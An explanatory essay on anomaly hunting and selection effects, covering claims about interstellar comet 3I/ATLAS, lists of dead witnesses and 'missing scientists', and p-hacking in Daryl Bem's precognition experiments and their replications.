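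Novella agreed that scientists should look for alien technology and that anomalies often lead to discoveries, but he objected to "anomaly hunting", in which people ignore how many chances there are to find an anomaly. Loeb had even thought it significant that the comet entered the solar system about 8,000 years ago, roughly when, he said, humans began to document their history. Novella replied that aliens planning so far ahead could not have known that humans would be using chemical rockets when the object arrived, so they had little reason to choose an orbit that such rockets cannot reach.

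The new objects Loeb mentions would be a good way to settle the matter. Astronomers could write down now which orbits, jets and chemical ratios count as odd, then see how often they occur. Physicists did much the same when they used the 2012 collisions to check an excess they had found in 2011. Astronomers should still expect some matches by chance. Among 30 objects with randomly oriented orbits, there is about an 11% chance that at least one will lie within 5° of the plane of the planets.

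Loeb has since applied his approach to unidentified objects in Earth's skies. In 2026 the White House chose him to lead a scientific council on them. Newsday's *Harvard professor with polarizing alien theories is picked* (2026) reports that he dismissed his critics as lacking the imagination to consider new ideas. He said he was starting from the assumption that humans had made the objects. He told Kovac (2026), in *The White House goes all in on aliens*, that many public claims were not worth pursuing but that there might be "some diamonds in the rough".

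### What happened to the comet

The July paper did make a testable prediction. If 3I/ATLAS or a probe from it were going to intercept Earth, the best arrival dates would be between 21 November and 5 December 2025. Nothing arrived, and the comet passed Earth on 19 December at a distance of about 269 million km.

Radio astronomers had also looked for signals from the comet. In *A Search for Radio Technosignatures from Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS*, Sheikh, Garcia Lopez and colleagues (2025) describe observing it for 7.25 hours in July with the Allen Telescope Array in California and detecting nearly 74 million narrowband signals. They removed the frequencies most crowded with human transmissions, then the signals whose frequency did not drift in the way the comet's motion would cause. They also compared the signals with those from a second beam pointing slightly away from the comet. They inspected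 the remaining 211 candidates by eye, and all were interference from human technology.

These researchers examined far more candidates than Loeb did, but they had clear rules for rejecting false ones and a control beam to show what interference looked like. *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope* (Jacobson-Bell, Croft and colleagues, 2025) reports a search on 18 December that used similar methods and got the same result. It ruled out any continuous transmitter at the searched frequencies that broadcasts equally in all directions with more than 0.1 watts, about a tenth of a mobile phone's power. Both searches would have missed a silent spacecraft, as Sheikh and colleagues acknowledged.

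The comet otherwise behaved much like other comets. Novella's *What Happened to Comet 3I/Atlas* (2026) describes how it grew a tail pointing away from the Sun, brightened as it approached and faded as it left. It was unusually rich in carbon dioxide, but it also contained water ice, carbon monoxide, cyanide and nickel. In June 2026, CBS News' *Interstellar comet that zoomed past Earth could be oldest and coldest object* reported a study suggesting that it was the oldest and coldest object ever seen in the solar system. So 3I/ATLAS may be very unusual without being artificial.

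In October 2025, Loeb put the chance that the object was not fully natural at 30% to 40%, according to Futurism's *Alien Space Cowboys*. Someone who began with odds of a million to one against would need a likelihood ratio of more than 400,000 to reach that range. After the comet passed Earth, he told the television channel NewsNation that it was most likely natural. He then objected to reports that he had changed his mind, because he had said the same in July, according to IBTimes UK's *3I/ATLAS Object Likely a Natural Comet, Says Harvard's Avi Loeb*. His October estimate is consistent with this, since it also made a natural origin more likely than not. In March 2026, Novella noted that Loeb was still emphasising the anomalies.

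## How conspiracy theories collect coincidences

Loeb and his colleagues searched a single comet for oddities. Conspiracy theorists often search a single event in the same way, going through photographs, timings and witness statements for details that the official account does not explain. They also search for deaths across thousands of people and many years, and assemble them into lists that seem too long to be chance. Both kinds of search offer many opportunities to find coincidences, and the searchers rarely record what they passed over.

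### One event, many details

In his 1999 article *Of Conspiracy Theories*, the philosopher Brian Keeley called facts or reports that do not fit the official account of an event "errant data". Some contradict the account, and it leaves others unexplained. His main example was the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. Timothy McVeigh drove away from the bombing in a car with no licence plate, which led a policeman to stop him. The missing plate seems a strangely careless mistake for someone who had planned so much else.

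A conspiracy theory can look better than the official account because it explains more of the reported details. Keeley gave this advantage little weight. Some of what people report about any event is false, so a theory that explains every report must be wrong somewhere. Even the true details may be unrelated to the event, because people do odd things for their own reasons.

The best-known example comes from the assassination of President Kennedy in Dallas on 22 November 1963. The day was sunny, but photographs show a man holding an open black umbrella near where the president was shot. Some researchers suggested that he was signalling to the gunmen, and one thought the umbrella had fired a poisoned dart. In 1978 a Dallas man named Louie Steven Witt told a committee of the House of Representatives that he was the "Umbrella Man" and had brought the umbrella to heckle Kennedy. The umbrella was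 a symbol of Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who had tried to appease Hitler, and Kennedy's father had supported Chamberlain's policy as ambassador to London.

Hardly anyone would have guessed this explanation, so being unable to think of an innocent reason for a strange detail is little evidence that none exists. A plot did not explain the umbrella very well either, since gunmen who can see their target have little need for a signal.

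Several hundred people were watching in or near the plaza. If 300 of them each had a 1% chance of doing something that would later look inexplicable, there was a 95% chance that at least one would. The 1% is only a guess, but people have studied those few minutes for decades, and a man with a camera, a limp or a radio might have attracted just as much suspicion.

### The deaths of the Kennedy witnesses

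In the 1960s Penn Jones Jr., a Texas newspaper editor, began compiling what became a famous list of people who had some connection with the assassination and had since died. In February 1967 the *Sunday Times* of London reported an actuary's calculation that the odds against so many witnesses dying by then were 100,000 trillion to one. The 1973 film *Executive Action* made the figure widely known.

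When the House committee asked about the calculation, the newspaper's legal manager, Antony Whitaker, replied that it was a careless journalistic mistake. The actuary had correctly answered the question he was given, which was the odds against 15 named people in the American population dying within a short time. The newspaper should have asked for the odds against any 15 deaths among all the people in the index of the Warren Commission, the official inquiry into the assassination. The staff noticed the error after the first edition and corrected later ones, but the first edition was the one sent to the United States.

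A figure as large as the actuary's is easy to get. If each of 15 people has a 7.4% chance of dying in the period, the chance that all 15 die is 0.074 to the 15th power, or about 1 in 100,000 trillion. But the commission took evidence from 552 witnesses. If each of them had the same 7.4% chance, about 41 deaths would be expected. At the overall American death rate of the time, roughly 0.95% a year, about 17 would be expected.

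This does not fully explain the list, because most of the people on it had died by violence or in accidents, which would be unusual among 552 ordinary witnesses. But many of them were not among the 552. Jones and others included reporters, acquaintances of people involved and relatives of witnesses, so they were drawing from a much larger group. Jacqueline Hess, who studied the deaths for the House committee, testified that no valid calculation was possible, because nobody could say how many people belonged to the group, or give their ages and occupations. The committee found no evidence that the assassination had caused any of the deaths she examined.

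Similar lists have appeared since. A British list links 25 deaths between 1982 and 1990 to defence work, much of it at the company GEC-Marconi. Another, from the 1990s, consists of people who had known Bill Clinton. In 2026 a new list reached the White House within about two months.

### How the list of missing scientists grew

William Neil McCasland, a 68-year-old retired general who had commanded the US Air Force's research laboratory, disappeared from his home in Albuquerque, New Mexico, on 27 February 2026. He had briefly been associated with UFO enthusiasts as a consultant on a work of fiction, and people online soon speculated that someone had abducted him for his secrets.

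They then looked for similar cases. One was Monica Reza, a rocket materials specialist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, who had vanished on a mountain hike eight months earlier. According to The Debrief's *Are scientists with knowledge of U.S. secrets disappearing*, "internet detectives" also noted the deaths of two of her JPL colleagues, then the death of an astronomer whose work JPL had supported. They added several more people over the following weeks. By 7 April, a post on X counted McCasland and seven others. The New York Post reported a ninth case on 9 April, the Daily Mail a tenth on 11 April and Fox News an eleventh on 17 April. In *Fact-checking claims about missing, dead scientists*, PolitiFact reporter Loreben Tuquero (2026) traced 14 names.

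The version that first reached the White House had ten:

| Person | Work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Hicks | Studied comets and asteroids; left JPL in 2022 | Died of heart disease, July 2023 |
| Frank Maiwald | Researcher at JPL | Died July 2024; no public cause |
| Anthony Chavez | Retired construction foreman at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory | Missing since May 2025 |
| Monica Reza | Rocket materials specialist at JPL | Missing since a hike in June 2025 |
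| Melissa Casias | Administrative assistant at Los Alamos | Went missing in June 2025; searchers later found her remains |
| Steven Garcia | Property custodian for a nuclear weapons contractor | Missing since August 2025 |
| Nuno Loureiro | Fusion physicist at MIT | A former fellow student killed him, December 2025 |
| Jason Thomas | Pharmaceutical researcher at Novartis | Went missing in December 2025; died in a lake |
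| Carl Grillmair | Astronomer at Caltech | Died in a shooting, February 2026; police arrested a suspect |
| William McCasland | Retired Air Force general | Missing since February 2026 |

The Fox News reporter who asked the White House about the list described it as ten American scientists with access to classified nuclear or aerospace material who had died or disappeared since mid-2024. Few of the people on it clearly fit that description. Hicks died a year before that period. Chavez, Casias and Garcia did not work as scientists, and Thomas worked on cancer drugs. McCasland had retired almost 13 years before. Tuquero found no evidence for the popular claim that nearly all of them had worked together, and could not determine whether those who studied nuclear science had worked on classified programmes.

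The later additions loosened the criteria further. The eleventh person, Amy Eskridge, founded a small institute in Huntsville, Alabama, to study antigravity and died in 2022. Another antigravity researcher, Ning Li, died in 2021 at 78, after years of illness. The House Oversight Committee's press release *Comer & Burlison Seek Information on Missing Nuclear and Rocket Scientists* had "scientists" in its title but "scientists and other personnel" in its first sentence.

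Each change adds possible cases. About 700,000 people work in American aerospace and nuclear jobs that require a top-secret clearance, and over 22 months they live a combined total of about 1.3 million years. A list that accepts any of the country's roughly two million researchers and goes back to Li's death in July 2021 covers about 9.5 million years of life, over seven times as many. Accepting natural deaths and disappearances as well as murders multiplies the number of possible cases further.

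The number of pairs on a list grows faster than the number of names. Ten names make 45 pairs and 14 make 91, and any pair might share an employer, a city, a research grant or a way of leaving home. The New York Post reported a "close professional connection" between Reza and McCasland through a research programme in the early 2000s, but Axios' *What to know about the missing scientists alarming Congress* found no evidence that they had worked together on any project. Among ten people, most with some link to aerospace or nuclear work, it would be surprising if none of the 45 pairs had such an overlap.

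### Searching as a crowd

A person who searched thousands of obituaries alone would know how many ordinary deaths he had discarded before finding ten strange ones, but when a crowd does the search, nobody knows how many it discarded.

Suppose 2,000 people are curious about the story and each looks up two deaths. If 1% of deaths have some feature that seems suspicious, such as a missing phone or an undisclosed cause, they will find about 40 suspicious cases among the 4,000. The people who find one post it, and at least 1,960 others have nothing to post. A reader sees about 40 strange deaths and no ordinary ones. The people who posted them may sincerely deny having searched for a pattern, because each looked up only two deaths.

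The crowd also chooses the subject. After the anthrax letters of 2001, people circulated a list of dead microbiologists. In 2026 the list could have been of virologists, bankers or journalists, but McCasland's disappearance happened to draw attention to aerospace and nuclear work. Once a theme catches on, people look hardest for cases similar to those they already have, so the next case is likely to resemble the last.

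Four of the first ten cases on the list were in California, four in New Mexico and two in Massachusetts, which Axios described as "deepening the mystery". The science writer Mick West replied in *The UAP “Body Count” Doesn’t Add Up* that Los Angeles, New Mexico and Boston have the country's largest concentrations of people with the relevant clearances, about 150,000 in all. He thought any cluster drawn from that workforce would be in those places "by geometry alone".

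That explanation is not enough. If 150,000 of the 700,000 workers live in those areas, the chance that ten workers picked at random all live there is about 1 in 5 million. West's other explanation, the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, is much better. He noted that none of the ten cases came from Huntsville, which has a comparable workforce and its own UFO lore. People had apparently been looking elsewhere. When they extended the list, they found three cases in or near Huntsville: Eskridge, Li and Joshua LeBlanc, a NASA engineer who had died in a car accident in 2025.

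Different groups had drawn up overlapping lists with different starting dates, which West also considered evidence against a pattern. This is a weaker point, since people investigating a real plot might also disagree about how far it extended, but it shows how many choices the compilers had.

### From social media to the FBI

On 15 April a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, about the list, and she said the administration would look into it. The next day President Trump told reporters he had just left a meeting on the subject. He called it "pretty serious stuff" but said he hoped it was random.

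On 20 April the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked the FBI for a briefing within a week and sent similar requests to NASA and the Departments of Energy and Defense. In its letter, the committee mentioned "a possible sinister connection" but acknowledged that it was relying on "unconfirmed public reporting". All eight footnotes cite articles in the Daily Mail, the New York Post and The Hill. The only article from The Hill, cited twice, reported how the president and press secretary had answered reporters' questions about the same list. The White House, Congress and the FBI had mostly reacted to the same news stories and to one another, though a reader who heard that all three were concerned might have taken this for three independent judgments.

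James Comer, the committee's chairman, said it was "very unlikely" to be a coincidence, according to Fortune (2026). He later told NewsNation that China, Iran, Russia, North Korea or several other countries could be involved, "or it could be a coincidence". His colleague Eric Burlison said, according to Fox News, that within about five months four or five people, all doing advanced aerospace research, had walked out of their front doors and never returned. Four people on the list did vanish between May and August 2025, but only one of them, Reza, did aerospace research, and she disappeared on a hike.

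Official replies have so far given the theory no support. NASA said that nothing related to the agency indicated a national security threat, according to CP24's *At least 10 scientists tied to sensitive US research have died* (2026). Trump said the investigation had so far found no evidence of a connection and promised a full report, according to Island Times' *FBI investigating recent deaths and disappearances of multiple US scientists*. The committee's deadline of 27 April passed without answers from the FBI, NASA or the Department of Energy. IBTimes UK's *Missing Scientists Deadline Passes With No FBI Answers* reports that only the Pentagon gave a substantive reply. The Pentagon said it had no active national security investigation into any missing person who had held a clearance for its most closely guarded programmes, which leaves the deaths unaddressed.

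In late April the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Fox News that the bureau was reviewing the separate state investigations at the White House's request and would produce a report "in short order". It does not appear to have published one. Two of the individual cases have progressed. On 29 April the FBI and federal prosecutors announced that Loureiro's killer, who had also shot two students dead at Brown University, had acted alone and probably out of dissatisfaction with his own life. On 31 May the authorities identified remains found near a handgun in a New Mexico forest as those of Casias.

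### How many deaths to expect

West calculated that without any plot, ordinary mortality among 700,000 cleared workers would produce about 4,000 deaths over 22 months, including 70 homicides and 180 suicides. The list had ten cases, two of them homicides.

The total is reasonable. It implies that 0.31% of these workers die each year, about a third of the rate for the whole population, which includes the very old. But his figures for homicide and suicide imply annual rates of about 5.5 and 14 per 100,000, close to the national averages. People with steady, well-paid jobs and security clearances are probably less likely than average to be murdered. If their risk were a third of the average, there would be about 23 homicides instead of 70, still more than ten times the number on the list.

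The figures also hold for the three areas where the first ten cases occurred. Among the 150,000 workers there, one would expect about 860 deaths, 15 homicides and 39 suicides.

Steven Novella made a cruder estimate in *What's With the Dead or Missing Scientists* (2026). He multiplied two million American researchers by the national death rate of 25 per million per day, which gives 50 deaths a day and 73,000 over four years. He acknowledged that this rate might not apply to scientists. Most Americans who die are past retirement age, so the rate is too high for a group of mainly working people.

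As a check, he assumed that 3% to 6% of the 800,000 Americans aged 25 to 65 who die each year worked in science. This gave 96,000 to 192,000 deaths over four years, and he thought the lower figure was close enough to his original 73,000. But 3% of Americans in that age group is about five million people, not two million, so the agreement is largely accidental. Applying the age group's death rate to two million researchers gives about 37,000 deaths, half his original figure.

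Novella also applied the national death rate to individual laboratories, and got 164 deaths over four years among JPL's 4,500 employees and 657 among 18,000 at Los Alamos. Both figures are also too high, but he added that even a tenth of the combined total would be 82 deaths, compared with the five people on the list from the two laboratories. His conclusion therefore holds despite the error, because the groups were so large that half the death rate, or even a tenth of it, would still produce far more deaths than are needed to make such a list.

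### What the base rates leave open

Novella concluded that the number of cases was at least a hundred times smaller than chance alone would produce. Someone could therefore easily have found ten cases even if there was no plot. The list does not show that fewer people died than expected, because nobody claimed that the ten cases were the only deaths in the workforce.

The base rates also don't rule out a small plot. If chance produces 4,000 deaths on average, the actual number will typically differ from that by about 63, the square root of 4,000, so ten extra murders would not be noticeable. Ten more would hardly stand out even among homicides alone, where the expected number is 70 and the typical variation is about 8.

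Explanations of the individual cases weaken the theory more than the general death rate does. Heart disease killed Hicks, and investigators found no link between Loureiro's death and his work. The man arrested for shooting Grillmair had previously trespassed on his property. Police did not suspect foul play in the case of Thomas, who had recently lost both parents. Each explanation removes a case from the list, regardless of how many Americans die each year. But Maiwald's cause of death is not public, and it cannot be inferred from a high death rate among other people.

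The relevant base rate for the disappearances on the list is the number of adults in similar jobs and places who vanish and stay missing. Skeptic's *The Mystery of Missing and Dead Scientists, Explained* (2026), an article by Michael Shermer, instead cites the FBI's figure of over 500,000 missing people a year. Many of those people are runaway children and most turn up fairly soon, so the figure is the wrong comparison for someone who has been gone for months.

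If, for illustration, 2 in every 100,000 adults disappear for that long each year, the 700,000 cleared workers would include about 26 such cases in 22 months. At that rate, the expected number at Los Alamos is only 0.36 a year, and the chance of two or more in a given year is about 5%. Chavez and Casias disappeared from its workforce within seven weeks of each other, but the same pattern at another laboratory would have attracted the same attention. Among ten institutions of that size, the chance that at least one has two or more disappearances in a given year is about 41%, or 13% if the true rate is half as high.

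These figures could be too high or too low. People with secure jobs may be less likely than others to vanish, which would make two cases more surprising. But Chavez was retired, so the calculation should also include thousands of former employees, which would make the two cases less surprising. Until someone finds the right rate, sceptics should be less confident about the disappearances than about the rest of the list.

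### The case for an investigation

Governments sometimes murder scientists. Between 2010 and 2020, assassins linked to foreign states killed five Iranian nuclear scientists with bombs or guns. A plot to kill scientists therefore has low but not negligible prior odds, unlike a plot to hide antigravity. A foreign campaign against American weapons experts would be serious enough to justify some investigation, even if it were very unlikely.

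The police might also miss a real link between the deaths. Patel pointed out that all of them were state cases, and a sheriff in New Mexico has little reason to compare notes with detectives in Los Angeles. The FBI can look for a common phone number, visitor or payment, any of which would be far better evidence of a link than the number of deaths. It can also find out who really had access to secrets, which neither Tuquero nor the people posting on X could do.

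Novella accepted this argument, although he expected the FBI to find nothing. As a young neurologist in Connecticut, he saw what seemed like too many cases of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a rare and fatal brain disorder. The cluster turned out to be statistical noise, but he thought it was right to check. Epidemiologists investigating a cluster of food poisoning also ask where the patients ate, because a shared restaurant would matter even if the number of cases were unremarkable.

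The details of the missing scientists list make a foreign plot less likely than the Iranian precedent might suggest. The Iranian killings were plainly assassinations, whereas it is hard to see what an enemy would gain by abducting a retired construction foreman or drowning a cancer researcher. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman, said the United States has thousands of nuclear experts, so losing ten would do its programme little harm.

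An investigation also has drawbacks. Relatives of several people on the list have said it is painful to see them in a conspiracy theory, and official interest keeps the theory in the news. A discreet check of the unexplained cases would have provided most of the benefit. Comer instead announced that a coincidence was very unlikely before his committee had received any briefings.

### A fair test

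Shermer's article sets out what the list leaves out, in a table with four cells:

| | Died or disappeared early | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| UFO, nuclear and military scientists | The cases on the list | Everyone else in these fields |
| Other scientists | Cases nobody collected | Everyone else |

The list contains only some of the people in the first cell. To show that this work is dangerous, someone would need numbers for all four cells and would have to find that a larger proportion of people die or disappear in the top row than in the bottom row.

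A researcher could get those numbers by setting the rules before counting any cases. The group might be everyone who held a particular clearance on 1 January 2027, whether or not they later retired. The outcomes might be homicide, a death that a coroner cannot explain, and any disappearance lasting more than 90 days. The researcher would then count every case in official records, not just those in the news, and compare the result with people of the same age, sex and region who do similar work without a clearance. The researcher would have to exclude the existing ten cases, because they suggested the idea.

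The curse of Tutankhamun also owes its fame to a list of deaths. The Australian epidemiologist Mark Nelson ran a similar test on it in a 2002 paper in the *British Medical Journal*. He used the archaeologist Howard Carter's records to identify 44 Westerners who had been in Egypt at the time, and counted 25 as exposed to the curse because they had attended events such as the opening of the burial chamber. Those 25 lived to an average age of 70 and the others to 75, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 44 people, the study could have missed a modest effect, but not the rapid series of deaths in the legend.

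The size of the group matters for the scientists too. Among all 700,000 cleared workers, a few murders would not stand out from the ordinary variation. But if the FBI had named the 1,000 most important weapons designers beforehand, West's rate would predict 0.1 homicides among them by chance in 22 months, and the probability of two or more would be about 1 in 210. Two murders would then be good reason for alarm, but they are unsurprising among everyone who might have ended up on the 2026 list.

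## Paranormal findings in published studies, and what new data showed

Setting the rules before looking at the data matters as much in an experiment as in a list of deaths. Psychologists choose when to stop collecting data, what to measure and whom to compare. With enough freedom in these choices, they can make a respectable-looking experiment support almost any claim, including that people sense the future.

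### How a study produces a false positive

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured how much four common choices matter. For each they simulated 15,000 experiments on random data, starting with 20 people per group and no real effect. The table shows how often a researcher with more freedom finds at least one p-value below 0.05, compared with 5% of the time for a single planned test:

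| What the researcher is free to do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Measure two related outcomes, and test each one and their average | 9.5% |
| Test after 20 people per group, then add 10 per group if the result is not significant | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions, and compare any two or all three | 12.6% |
| Choose outcomes and sample size | 14.4% |
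| Choose outcomes, sample size and the use of gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

The combined rate is so high because the options multiply. Three ways to use the outcomes, two sample sizes, three ways to handle gender and four comparisons of conditions make 72 possible analyses. These overlap heavily because they use much of the same data, but together they produce a false positive about as often as 18 independent tests would.

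Checking the results before deciding whether to collect more data makes a false positive more likely, because the p-value fluctuates as data come in and each check is another chance for it to fall below 0.05. Someone who starts with 10 people per group, checks after each further person per group and gives up at 50 will get a false positive 22% of the time. Many researchers think the practice does little harm, and about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to it in a survey that Simmons and colleagues cite.

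The team also ran a real experiment that appeared to show that listening to a song can make people younger, which is impossible. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. According to their birth dates, those who heard the Beatles song were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040).

That account was true but left a lot out. The team tested 34 students, some of whom heard a third song. They checked the results after roughly every ten students and asked about many other things, including politics and Canadian quarterbacks. The difference was significant only after they adjusted for the age of each student's father. Without the adjustment, the p-value was 0.33.

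This kind of freedom lets a researcher get a false finding without many unpublished failures. A false positive takes an average of 20 attempts when the false-positive rate is 5%, but fewer than two when it is 61%.

### Nine experiments on precognition

In the same year, a leading psychology journal published evidence for precognition, the ability to sense future events that nobody could predict by ordinary means. In *Feeling the Future*, Bem (2011) described nine experiments with 1,050 students at Cornell University, where he was a professor. He took familiar psychological experiments and reversed the order of events.

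In one experiment, students saw 48 words and then typed all the words they could remember. A computer then chose 24 of the words at random for the students to practise. Practice normally helps people remember words, but here it came too late to help. The students had still recalled slightly more of the words they later practised than of the others.

In another experiment, students saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the picture and its position after each guess. When the picture was erotic, students guessed correctly 53.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For other pictures, the rate was 49.8%.

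The table gives the main result of each experiment. The effect size, d, is the average effect divided by the standard deviation among participants. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small.

| Experiment | What the students seemed to do | Participants | p-value | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guess where an erotic picture would appear | 100 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Make choices that avoided an unpleasant picture | 150 | 0.009 | 0.20 |
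| 3 | Judge a picture faster if a word with a similar feeling followed | 100 | 0.007 | 0.26 |
| 4 | The same, with words matched to the pictures | 100 | 0.014 | 0.23 |
| 5 | Prefer an unpleasant picture that the computer would later flash repeatedly | 100 | 0.014 | 0.22 |
| 6 | The same, and the reverse for erotic pictures | 150 | 0.037 and 0.039 | 0.15 and 0.14 |
| 7 | Reject a picture that would later become boring | 200 | 0.096 | 0.09 |
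| 8 | Recall words they would later practise | 100 | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| 9 | The same, with more practice | 50 | 0.002 | 0.42 |

Eight of the nine experiments had a one-tailed p-value below 0.05. One-tailed p-values count only results in the predicted direction and are half as large as the usual two-tailed ones. With two-tailed values, seven of the nine experiments were still significant.

If each experiment had only a 5% chance of a false positive, at least eight of nine would succeed about once in 3 billion such series. If each had a 61% chance, it would happen about once in 13. Nobody has shown that Bem made all the flexible choices that Simmons and colleagues simulated, so the second figure only illustrates how much the evidence depends on how he did the analyses.

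### Exploring data and testing a hypothesis

Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011), in *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, argued that Bem had partly used the same data to find and test his hypotheses. They quoted a chapter in which he had advised young psychologists to examine data from every angle and "go on a fishing expedition for something—anything—interesting". They accepted exploring data as long as researchers disclose it and then test what they find on new data.

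The curtain experiment used five kinds of picture: erotic, romantic, positive, neutral and negative. Bem reported an effect for the erotic ones, but Wagenmakers and colleagues suspected that he would have reported a different effect if participants had guessed well with positive pictures or unusually badly with negative ones. If an effect in either direction for any of the five kinds would have counted, the Bonferroni correction raises the two-tailed p-value from 0.014 to 0.07. No correction is necessary if Bem chose erotic pictures beforehand, as his paper states, and a dated record of his plan would have shown whether he did.

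Bem's experiments show other signs of exploration. He tested men and women separately in Experiment 5, although he wrote that earlier research had found no consistent sex difference. In Experiment 2 he changed the procedure after 100 sessions, ran 50 more and pooled the results.

An exploratory finding from Experiment 6 led to a small follow-up test in the same paper. After the students chose between pictures, the computer showed each picture 4, 6, 8 or 10 times, depending on the session. With ordinary pictures, there was no significant effect at 4, 6 or 8 showings, but students who would see a picture ten times chose it only 46.8% of the time (two-tailed p = 0.04). Bem called this serendipitous and suggested that students avoided the pictures because they would later be bored by them. If there were no real effect, testing four groups at the 0.05 level would produce at least one false positive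 about 19% of the time.

Bem then tested the idea on 200 new students in Experiment 7. They chose the picture 49.1% of the time, and this was the only one of the nine experiments that failed. He thought his mistake was showing the pictures long enough for students to notice them. He had also predicted a stronger effect in people who bore easily, and their result was significant (p = 0.019), so he could still regard the experiment as a partial success.

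Bem had some good answers to the charge of p-hacking. He reported several analyses of the same data to show that they agreed, and he disclosed some failures, including personality measures that predicted nothing and a small experiment with chance results. He and the statisticians Utts and Johnson also pointed out, in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, that four of the nine experiments repeated others in the series.

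The repeats are less reassuring than they sound because they were not exact. Experiment 4 changed how words and pictures were paired, Experiment 6 used different pictures for men and women, and Experiment 9 added a practice exercise. Simmons and colleagues warned that a modified repeat leaves researchers free to choose a different measure or comparison each time. Their own experiment with the Beatles song was the second of two and seemed to extend the first.

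### How strong were the published results?

Wagenmakers and colleagues also thought the evidence would be weak even if Bem had planned every analysis. They calculated Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are under each hypothesis. Each likelihood is averaged over the effect sizes the hypothesis allows, weighted by how plausible each size seems beforehand. Only one of the ten tests favoured precognition by a factor of more than three. Three favoured chance by that much, and the other six gave little evidence either way.

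Bem and colleagues replied that their critics had assumed absurdly large effects. The critics' calculation gave a 57% probability that the effect size, if precognition was real, would be at least 0.8, and a 6% probability that it would be above 10. Under that assumption, Bem's modest results counted against precognition because effects that large would have produced much stronger results. His team instead assumed a 90% probability that the effect size was no larger than 0.5. Multiplying the Bayes factors from the nine experiments then gave 13,669 in favour of precognition, compared with 0.63 under the critics' assumption.

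Wagenmakers's group maintained that their conclusion held under a range of assumptions, according to Bayesian Spectacles' *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*. Bem and colleagues seem to be right that psychologists would not expect effects above 0.8 in such experiments. But neither side's choice of effect sizes corrects for selection in the data. If flexible analysis had only tripled each of the nine Bayes factors, it would have multiplied their product by 3^9, or 19,683, which is more than the full product of 13,669.

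The prior odds matter too. Even if we accept the larger figure, someone who began with odds of a million to one against precognition would end with odds of about 73 to one against. For illustration, Wagenmakers and colleagues used a prior probability of 1 in 100 billion billion. One of their reasons for starting low was that casinos make a profit. A roulette player who could foresee the colour 53.1% of the time, and who started with €100 and bet €10 a spin, would have a 48.6% chance of reaching €1 million before going broke. Bem's effect might work only for erotic pictures, but that would make it an even stranger ability.

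### Repeating the memory experiments

Bem invited other researchers to repeat his work and offered them his software. He expected the experiments on word practice and on judging pictures to be the easiest to replicate, and those with erotic or unpleasant pictures to be harder.

*Failing the Future* (Ritchie, Wiseman and French, 2012) reports three preregistered attempts to repeat one of the word-practice experiments exactly. They had 150 participants in total and a combined p-value of 0.83. According to Live Science's *Controversial Psychic Ability Claim Doesn't Hold up in New Experiments*, Bem responded that a few failures could not refute his finding, and that sceptical experimenters might unwittingly have discouraged psychic performance. The computer gave most of the instructions, so the experimenters had little opportunity to influence participants by ordinary means.

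Galak, LeBoeuf and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting the Past*, ran seven versions of the word-practice experiments with 3,289 participants. They set a minimum sample size for the experiments they recruited for, and did not download data from any experiment until it had ended. Six of the seven found no effect and one had a slightly significant result, according to Science-Based Medicine's *The Power of Replication*. If there were no real effect, seven independent tests would still give at least one significant result about 30% of the time. Galak and colleagues also combined all known attempts to repeat these experiments, including other people's, and found an average effect of 0.04, which they could not distinguish from zero.

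Replications help readers only if journals publish them. Bem's paper and the study by Galak and colleagues appeared in the same journal, but according to Science-Based Medicine, the journal had "relented" in agreeing to publish a replication at all. If editors accept surprising successes and reject failed replications, readers don't see a fair sample of the results, even when each study is preregistered.

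Bem and other researchers later combined 90 experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. The meta-analysis, which has the same main title as his original paper, *Feeling the Future*, covers 12,406 participants in 33 laboratories. The average effect was 0.09, with a p-value of about 1 in 8 billion. The average was 0.06 for independent replications alone.

A p-value that small rules out chance as the explanation for the average if the studies are unbiased and the collection is complete. It does not rule out a small bias shared by many of the studies. Wagenmakers and colleagues had already warned that a meta-analysis might be significant simply because some of its experiments involved too much exploration. Most of the tests in the meta-analysis found no sign that p-hacking or selective publication had distorted the results, but such tests can only estimate what is missing.

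In their meta-analysis, *Feeling the future*, Bem and his co-authors also tried to explain why the word-practice experiments had done so badly. They pointed out that Galak and colleagues ran 87% of their sessions online without supervision, and unsupervised participants may well pay less attention. Leaving out the online experiments raises the average effect for this type of experiment to 0.06, with a p-value of 0.05. Bem and his co-authors also suspected that psychic ability works better in tasks that people do quickly and without conscious thought, and memorising words is slow. But in 2011 Bem had listed these same experiments among the easiest to replicate, so he had not predicted that slow thinking would spoil them, and the idea needed a new test.

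*A preregistered multi-lab replication of Maier et al. (2014, Exp. 4)* tested whether 2,004 people tended to avoid unpleasant pictures before a computer had chosen them. The original study had slightly favoured the effect, with a Bayes factor of 2, but the new data favoured chance by a factor of 4.38.

### A test designed by both sides

The Transparent Psi Project tried to remove as many grounds for dispute as possible before collecting data. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, describe how 29 experts, including Bem, agreed on a design for repeating the curtain experiment. Fifteen of the experts accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 did not.

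The researchers preregistered the hypothesis, the analysis and the rule for stopping. They planned to check the results after 37,836 trials with erotic pictures and then at up to four later points, and to announce a conclusion only if four different statistical tests agreed. The repeated checks did not raise the risk of a false positive, because the researchers had set the number of checks in advance and used stricter criteria to correct for them.

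They also posted the data online as it came in, so nobody could quietly drop participants or leave a disappointing study unreported. Each experimenter had to submit a video of a practice session to show that they followed the instructions.

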